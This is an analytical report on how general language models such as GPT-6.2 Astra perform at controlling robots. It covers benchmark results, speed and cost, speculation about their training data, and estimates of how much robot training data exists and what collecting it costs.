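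None of those nine models is the newest any more. Results on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, show how much changed in two months. The test has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each and human annotators recording the mistakes. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2%. Those rates are roughly 94 and 198 successes out of 480, a difference too large to be chance. The success rate at lifting a slice of bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt. All 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

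### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, a test in which each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a given melody on a toy piano, making a winning chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. The company had previewed AA-Robotics, a test with real robot arms, the month before.

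A model first gets five practice episodes on each task, each in a new scene. It is then tested on ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. Its weights don't change, but it does gain a little experience with the robot.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The standard error of each figure is about five percentage points, so Astra's lead is fairly certain, but the order of the other two is not. Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing the piano, using an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor belt.

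Every model failed at loading the dishwasher and the washing machine. In 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the drum. Sliding abacus beads takes much less dexterity than gathering up a shirt, which changes shape at every touch.

### Playground's combined ranking

Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, merges results from many benchmarks into one rating. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model designed for robots. The ratings work like those of chess players:

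odds of outscoring a rival = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051, and π0, the best model in the index in October 2024, is rated about 1250. The 801-point difference implies odds of about 100 to 1 that Astra does better than π0 on a given benchmark.

The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Specialised robot models have kept improving at the slower pace. The faster trend is a weak basis for forecasts because it rests on only three months and a few releases. The change on precision tasks is harder to dismiss, because the leader's odds on them hardly moved in the year to August 2026 and then rose 21-fold in three months. GPT-6 Astra's worst results on RoboDojo were also on precision tasks.

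### Slow, expensive and weak at contact

While π0 sends up to 50 motor commands a second, GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 18.6 seconds for one decision in Nvidia's test, as 徐 reports. In XDOF's test, the average delay fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 with GPT-6.2 Astra, but 40 decisions would still take almost seven minutes. A robot that stands still for ten seconds can't catch a falling object or respond when a mug begins to slip. When Astra controlled the walking of a four-legged robot, which needs 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so it depends on a network connection.

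Cost depends heavily on how often the model fails:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Playground found that the best language model completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots, at $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. That implies about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. At the same price per attempt, a model that succeeded nine times in ten would cost about $13 per completed task. Toropov's simpler attempts cost about $5 each, while SenseTime and its partners recorded more than four hours and $55 for putting a pen into a holder.

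The interface also affects token use. According to its full title, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens for Astra.

The models' more fundamental weakness is in handling physical contact. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real arms after 33 attempts because Astra's unsafe commands had damaged the equipment.

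A group at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it the readings from touch sensors on the gripper as images, next to the camera pictures. 徐 reports that average success rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. Astra used the touch images to work out which way the key was jammed. It could therefore use touch data while acting, with only a few examples and no further training.

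In RoboColiseum, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the instructions included gripping the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently carry out the grasp, and the physical common sense it lacked could be stated in a sentence.

### What Astra may have learned from

Most studies describe Astra as a model without robot training, but researchers can only confirm that they did none themselves. Zhang and colleagues specify that they did no robot-specific training for the evaluation and kept the model's weights fixed. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* uses the broader phrase "without any robot training", which also covers OpenAI's training data that outside evaluators can't check.

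OpenAI's statements don't establish whether GPT-6 Astra's training data included robot recordings or simulations. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It lists computer use, software engineering and science among the model's strengths, but not robotics. In November the company disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups. A spokesperson told Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had expected progress in robotics to come from models like the video generator Sora, until the general models proved directly applicable to robots. This suggests that Astra's skill with robots surprised the company.

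OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, and 未尽研究 reports that the company's humanoid laboratory in San Francisco has collected robot data on a large scale since early 2025. The reports discussed here contain no evidence that any of this data was used to train Astra. A model could also have been trained on some robot data by accident, since collections such as DROID and the question sets made from them are public.

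People in the industry have suggested other sources for the skill. According to 徐, some believe that OpenAI paid large numbers of annotators to build 3D models and label paths through space, while others believe that the skill is a by-product of learning to program. Li Tianyu of the company 源策未来 thinks Astra learned to understand three dimensions through code, during reinforcement learning in virtual environments.

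OpenAI's launch demonstrations make both ideas plausible. They included a circuit board and a car transmission, and Williams says 3D modelling stood out. To place a gear in a design program, a model must choose three coordinates and a rotation, look at the resulting image and correct the error. A gripper target has the same form, plus one number for how far the gripper opens. Using a computer from screenshots is a similar loop in two dimensions. None of this involves friction or force. That would fit GPT-6 Astra's early results, which were strong on position and weak on contact.

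Playground has the best numerical evidence. Across 21 language models, skill at controlling robots mostly follows skill at coding, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, or about nine times the predicted odds under Playground's formula. Most of that gap opened after September. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

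Playground believes that laboratories now fine-tune their models for robots, but concedes that it can't identify the cause of the improvement from its public results. More training on 3D design could also explain it. The cause may well differ between versions. Coding and computer use could explain much of what the September model did, but not the jump in November.

Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.7, one of its older models, made progress on robot tasks that was "not the result of a concerted effort" to improve robotics. That rules out a dedicated programme, but the training data may still have included some robot data. The statement also doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which also rates well above the coding trend.

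### Necessary, useful or neither

If Astra's training contained no robot data, Astra alone is enough to prove that such data isn't necessary for the tasks it can do, such as putting blocks into bowls or lifting a bowl to test its grip. If it learned from text, code and images instead, the results favour the view that web data is enough. If OpenAI trained it in simulators with realistic physics, the results favour the view that physical data matters but need not come from robots. If its training did include robot recordings, the results provide little evidence about whether robot data is necessary.

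Even the most favourable case would not show how much robot data could add, because that takes a controlled comparison with other data. None of the studies above includes one for a model of Astra's size. GPT-6.2 Astra still fails in more than half of its attempts on Ember-0, so it has plenty of room to improve. 徐 reports that some people in the industry expect the weakness at contact to shrink once general models train on enough records of physical contact. Trained robot models already do better on some of these tasks, and GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per chore. O'Shei cites MIT's Russ Tedrake, who argues that companies on factory floors collect data about their own sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

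These are all gains in controlling robots, and a model can be good at that but bad at answering questions about objects, or the other way round. If OpenAI did fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra for robots, the same data might have contributed to its better scores on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, the Google researchers' test of questions that people find easy. But both improvements arrived in the same release, so outsiders can't tell whether they share a cause.

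These failures suggest that if robot data can teach a general model something text can't, it is more likely to help the model answer questions about whether a part will fit, jam or slip than questions about what a pot is for. One sentence about handles was enough to correct the grip on the pot, so more text could have taught the model the same thing. It is harder to think of a sentence that would get the round puzzle piece into its slot.

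## How much robot data exists, what it costs and how much would be needed

General models are still weak at tasks that depend on contact, and some people in the industry expect more records of contact to fix that. It is hard to say how many such records exist, because researchers measure them differently. In their survey, Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of the papers report training data in incompatible units or give no amount. Some count episodes (also called trajectories), and others count hours.

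A Toyota dataset gives a rough way to convert demonstration counts into hours. Lin and colleagues used a curated part of Open X-Embodiment, the shared pool of robot recordings, with 466,415 demonstrations totaling 1,150 hours, or about nine seconds each. At that length, the 130,000 episodes used to train RT-1 would total about 320 hours, and the roughly one million trajectories in all of Open X-Embodiment would total about 2,500.

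Later projects report hours directly, and the totals have grown fast. *LingBot-VLA*, one of the robot models that Kadam and Parsa cover, was trained on about 20,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* was trained on more than 100,000 hours that people recorded with hand-held grippers. Maniformer, a Chinese company that collects and supplies robot training data, describes a collection of about 207,000 hours in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026).

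| Year | Model or collector | Hours | What made the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RT-1 | about 320 (estimate) | robots |
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | about 2,500 (estimate) | robots |
| 2024 | π0 | about 10,000 | robots |
| 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | robots and other collection devices |
| 2026 | LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 | robots |
| 2026 | GEN-1 | more than 500,000 | devices worn by people |
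| 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | more than 100,000 | hand-held grippers |
| 2026 | Maniformer | about 207,000 | robots |

The largest totals now come mostly from people wearing or holding devices. For collections made by robots alone, the table's figures rise from 10,000 hours in 2024 to 207,000 in 2026, doubling about every six months.

### Robot movements counted as tokens

Nobody can compare hours with words directly, but the action tokens in the Toyota study allow a rough sum. The encoding turned each 1.6-second burst of movement into 42.1 tokens on average, so

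42.1 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 26 tokens per second

26.3 × 3,600 seconds × 20,000 hours ≈ 1.9 billion tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, according to Potter. LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours therefore come to about 1/160 of that amount, and Maniformer's 207,000 hours to about 1/15.

GPT-3 is an outdated comparison, since Potter estimates that the largest models of 2026 were trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Matching even ten trillion would take about 106 million hours of recorded movement, about 500 times the size of Maniformer's collection.

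The supply of text is also limited. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimated the stock of public human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Potter, who still used that estimate in October 2026, also cites Epoch AI's finding that the training sets of language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, a training set of 20 trillion tokens would pass 300 trillion after four doublings, or two years. A laboratory that had used up the good text would have a reason to try robot data even if it improved models less per token than text had.

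### Camera frames and repetition

The sum counts only movements, but a robot's cameras record far more data than its joints do. The roboticist Chris Paxton notes in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that each image takes at least hundreds of tokens, but he counts only one useful token per frame because neighbouring frames repeat each other. The table shows both counts for 20,000 hours, assuming ten frames a second and 200 tokens per image.

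| What counts | Tokens per second | Tokens in 20,000 hours | Compared with GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful token per frame | 10 | 0.7 billion | 1/420 |
| Movements as action tokens | 26 | 1.9 billion | 1/160 |
| All images from one camera | 2,000 | 144 billion | about half |
| All images from three cameras | 6,000 | 432 billion | 1.4 times |

Depending on how they are counted, the same robot recordings amount to either a tiny fraction of GPT-3's text or more than all of it. The larger figures mostly count nearly identical images repeatedly. Video often makes up 90% or more of a robot dataset, according to West's *The data layer tax for robot learning*, a post for a company that sells data software to robotics teams. Video files stay manageable because they store a complete image only occasionally and record only the changes in between. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the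 venture capital firm Wing, gives the example of a gripper slowly approaching a cup, where 30 frames contain much less information than 30 tokens of text.

Token counts also don't measure how widely the information in a token applies. The sentence "wet glass is slippery" applies to every wet glass, while a trajectory shows one gripper losing its hold on one glass. But the trajectory may record exactly how far the gripper had closed when the glass began to slide, which the sentence leaves out. Neither 1/160 nor 1.4 measures how much a model already trained on the web would learn from the recordings.

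### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage measures data in years rather than tokens. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from a figure that Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence had posted online, which is that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. This is plausible, since someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read 12.6 trillion words in that time. The largest robot dataset that Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

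The estimate assumes that a robot needs as many years of recordings as a person would need to read a language model's training text. In The Robot Report's 2025 interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, Goldberg says he expects robots to need much more, because acting is more complex than language. But robot models can learn from other data first. V-JEPA 2 learned from internet video and then needed only 62 hours of robot data to pick up and place objects.

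The estimate also assumes that collection stays at one year of data per year, but it is already faster. In November 2025 Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of data each year, which would close the gap in 1,700 years. Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, collects video of people much faster. Its app takes in 4.9 years of video a day, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, which would close the gap in 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would shorten that to about seven months.

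Goldberg would not accept Figure's video as a substitute for robot data. He says YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, and that computer vision won't be able to recover precise finger and object movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. He also considers simulation unreliable for handling objects. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether human video and simulation count toward the total.

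Paxton's reply counts both. He aims for two trillion tokens, the size of Llama-2's training text. At ten useful tokens a second, one robot working day and night would need about 6,300 years. He multiplies this by ten for time when the robot is idle or learns nothing new, and rounds up to 70,000 years. Then he brings in more robots, and adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data:

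70,000 ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton says he doesn't know whether the sources combine in this way. If simulation and human video teach a robot the same things, together they shorten the project only by a factor of ten, to seven years. If the hard part is the contact between a gripper and an object, and only real robots can record it, the project takes 70 years.

Sergey Levine's estimate is the smallest. Wing quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company's robot data was "between one and two orders of magnitude" smaller than the datasets used for multimodal training. Measured from π0's 10,000 hours, the target would be 100,000 to a million hours, and Maniformer's collection is already within that range.

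MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate among six leading roboticists, held at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, on whether data will "solve robotics and automation". Goldberg accepts that it eventually will, but he expects conventional engineering to produce useful robots sooner. Investors are funding humanoid robots while the question remains open. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that this is more than double the record set in 2025.

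All of these people are asking what it would take to build a general-purpose robot. None of them estimates what an extra hour of robot data would add to a general model that has already been trained on the equivalent of 100,000 years of reading. A shortage of data doesn't explain why that question is still open. About 80,000 robot recordings, probably a few hundred hours, seemed to add six points to RoboTracer's score on distances in photographs. Public collections contain several times as much, enough to repeat that test with a proper control.

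### What GEN-0's scaling law measures

A better way to judge how much data a model needs is to train it on increasing amounts, plot its error and extend the curve. A formula fitted to these measurements, called a scaling law, predicts how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. Language models follow scaling laws closely enough that laboratories use them to plan their spending.

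In Generalist AI's scaling law for GEN-0, the error falls as the number of trajectories grows, at a rate set by a constant, α. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which would be 1,024 times as much if α were 0.1. The company's text doesn't give a value for α, so outsiders can't work out from it how much more data would be worth buying.

To fit the law, Generalist AI trained copies of the model on different portions of its 270,000 hours of data. It then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks and measured how far the copy's predicted movements differed from those people had made in recordings it had not trained on. More pretraining data lowered this error on all 16 sets. It also raised success rates on real robots, even when the later training used only 5.6 hours of recordings. Evaluators compared the robots without knowing which model they were watching. The people and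 places in the later recordings were different from those in the pretraining data, so the models could not have improved by recognising places they had already seen.

The company uses the law to forecast how well a model would handle clothes after a billion trajectories. If GEN-0's trajectories average 17 seconds, as DROID's do, 270,000 hours contain about 57 million of them. A billion is more than 17 times that number, and the curve may not keep its shape that far beyond the data.

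Other results suggest that D alone is too simple a measure, because it counts an hour in a new kitchen the same as another hour at the same table. Generalist AI itself found that the quality and variety of the data matter more than the amount, and RT-1's developers found the same about variety four years ago. According to Kadam and Parsa, LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, while adding more of Ma and colleagues' more repetitive robot recordings stopped helping well before 5,000 hours.

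None of these scaling results measures anything outside robotics. The closest is LLaVA's improvement with more of Chen and colleagues' questions, but that was only near transfer. We also can't infer gains elsewhere from a falling error in predicted movements. Zhang and colleagues' models got much better at questions about robots without getting better at controlling them, and models could also get better at controlling robots without getting better at questions about them.

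### Why teleoperation is expensive

Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce at most eight hours of data, and each hour occupies a robot and a person. Potter adds that operators usually can't feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work clumsy. As he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. The text used to train language models was already on the web.

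Paxton guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about a billion dollars. If they ran around the clock, that would be about $114 per robot-hour. If only a tenth of that time yields useful data, as he assumes, each useful hour would cost more than $1,100.

Cheaper robots help reduce the cost of collecting data. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton recalls paying about $30,000 for a single Franka arm, the kind used to collect the DROID dataset. A kit with four smaller arms, based on a 2023 design called ALOHA, now costs about the same.

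Better controls and practice also increase how much data an operator can collect per hour. Maniformer timed operators using a robot to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind it. The median attempt took 35.7 seconds when hand controllers ran every part of the robot, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the operator's headset steered the wheels and the robot's head. Over five to seven weeks of practice, six operators improved from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. But operators in virtual-reality headsets felt discomfort after about 19 minutes, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

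A robot can also collect data by itself. In *Learning Where it Matters* (2026), researchers had a robot practise only the hardest part of a task, where it makes contact. It recorded three to five times as many episodes as human operators in the same time, mainly because nobody had to put the objects back by hand after each attempt. It also covered the possible starting positions evenly, while the operators covered them sparsely. A robot that practises alone chooses its own movements, so its recordings come closer to the experiments that advocates of physical interaction have in mind.

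### Figure's billion dollars and the glut of cheap recordings

Figure has committed to spend more than a billion dollars on data and computing over twelve months, but it doesn't say how it will divide the money. It collects video of people. Anyone can download its app, record themselves folding laundry or stocking shelves, and get paid. In four months people uploaded 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. Figure says it built the system because vendors could not supply enough data of the quality and variety it wanted.

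According to the company, every 1,000 hours of its video include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. DROID's 350 hours cover 564 scenes, a rate of about 1,600 per 1,000 hours. The two projects may define a setting differently, and new settings become harder to find as a collection grows. Even so, DROID, a small academic dataset, seems to have far more variety per hour because its collectors deliberately moved the robot around.

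Recordings of people are now so common that the main problem is their quality. Yao Maoqing, chairman of Maniformer, says in Peng's *机器人低质数据泛滥* (2026) that some companies began using 200,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers in the second half of 2025, and that many now claim a million. Yao also confirmed an industry rumor that one buyer of a million hours could use only 10 to 20% of them. At that rate, a usable hour costs five to ten times the advertised price. Yao blames suppliers who record whatever is convenient, especially bare hands folding clothes in front of a single camera, and says that some resell the same recordings at a discount. Maniformer competes with those suppliers, so it has an interest in criticizing them.

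### Recordings that hide the reason for an action

Robot recordings can have less obvious flaws. Maniformer's researchers placed a block outside the robot's initial view and had operators make the robot pick it up with whichever hand was nearer. They recorded the demonstrations in three ways, trained a copy of π0.5 on each set, and tested each copy 30 times.

| How the operator worked | Model chose the correct arm | Model placed the block |
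|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only what the robot saw, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Saw only what the robot saw, and made the robot lean over and look before choosing | 100% | 60% |

An operator who can see the block reaches for it with the correct arm, but the recorded images don't show the reason for the choice. The model therefore learns to pick an arm at random, which gives 50%. The jump to 100% came from having the robot look for the block before the operator chose an arm, so that the recording included the evidence for the choice. Peng's article attributes the jump to the operator and the robot sharing a view, but the middle row shows that sharing a view helped in only one more trial out of 30.

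A general model that learned from such recordings would have a similar problem. Suppose a program generates the question of which arm the robot should use and takes the answer from the recording. If the picture doesn't show the block, training rewards the model for guessing confidently. Recordings in which the robot leans over to look could be more valuable than ordinary photographs, because they show someone working out what they need to see.

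Maniformer found that a model copies wasted motion from its training demonstrations. When 80% of the demonstrations included pauses and detours, the model reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and took 29% longer. Scaling laws like GEN-0's have a weakness here because they score a model on how closely it matches what people did, so a model that copied every detour would score very well.

Faulty calibration is harder to see. If a robot's shoulder sensor is off by three degrees, the computed position of a hand 60 centimetres away is off by about three centimetres, and any question about distance that a program generates from that position will have the wrong answer. Maniformer's team shifted the joint readings in training data for a task with test tubes. The model succeeded in 63.3% of attempts at the precise part of the task when all the readings were correct, 66.7% when a quarter were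 correct, and 26.7% when none were. They think the model tolerated the errors by relying more on the cameras than on the joint readings, which fits the finding in *Qwen-VLA* that joint angles added little. But the model had not ignored the readings completely, because it failed all 30 attempts on a robot whose own readings were off.

These experiments cover a few tasks and a single model, sometimes with one training run each, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

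### Data from robots at work

The cheapest robot data would come from robots that customers already pay for. In what Goldberg calls a "data flywheel", robots do useful work, their recordings are used to improve them, and the improved robots take on related tasks. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours), almost as much as Maniformer has. Goldberg still puts the largest robot dataset at one year, so he evidently doesn't count package sorting as data for a general-purpose robot.

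Factory robots could produce enough data by volume. Factories had over four million industrial robots in 2023, according to Paxton. If all of them ran around the clock and saved their movements, they would produce 96 million hours of data a day. That is nine trillion tokens at the Toyota rate, or 30 times GPT-3's training text. But a robot that welds the same seam on every car produces little new information after the first few cars. Goldberg says companies save little of this data, partly because it is so repetitive.

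Paxton makes the sceptical case in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. To be useful at work, a robot has to succeed in about 97 to 99.9% of attempts, and the easiest way to achieve that is to keep its surroundings the same. A robot in such a place rarely encounters anything new, and as it improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Xiaomi raised a robot's success rate at fitting a self-tapping nut from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which cut failures per thousand attempts from 98 to 20, and a 99.9% success rate would leave one.

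Robots can also face too many different situations for data to cover them all. Paxton uses 18 numbers to describe the position of a two-armed robot on wheels and six for each object nearby. If each number can take ten values, a scene with one object has 10²⁴ possible arrangements and one with five has 10⁴⁸. Most of these arrangements never occur or don't matter, but a robot on one production line sees almost none of the others.

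By contrast, Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes warehouse-scanning robots and sells the data, told Lichtenberg that useful data is repetitive, because only daily recordings of the same place show how an operation changes over time. The two views can both be right, since repetition helps a model learn how one warehouse works, while a general model needs to learn what warehouses, kitchens and workshops have in common.

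Data from robots in everyday use could improve general models only if several conditions were met. The robots would have to be good enough to sell before that data existed, which is why Goldberg wants to combine learning with conventional engineering. They would have to work in places that keep changing, such as homes. When a robot got stuck, someone would have to show it what to do, as remote operators at Weave Robotics and 1X already do for robots in homes. The owners would have to save the recordings, including those of failures.

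The recordings would also have to contain information that text and images lack. Ambi's packages would teach a model little about judging weight by appearance, even if the machines weigh them, because a sealed parcel can look the same whether it holds a pillow or dumbbells. A robot that unpacked groceries could pair the look of a melon with its weight thousands of times.

Finally, the recordings would have to reach a laboratory that trains general models. Paxton expects pooling the data to be the biggest difficulty, and Figure describes its own collection as exclusive. Google could do this most easily, because it has both the Gemini models and its sister company Waymo. But Waymo's cars are built to avoid touching anything, so their recordings contain hardly any physical contact, which general models handle worst.
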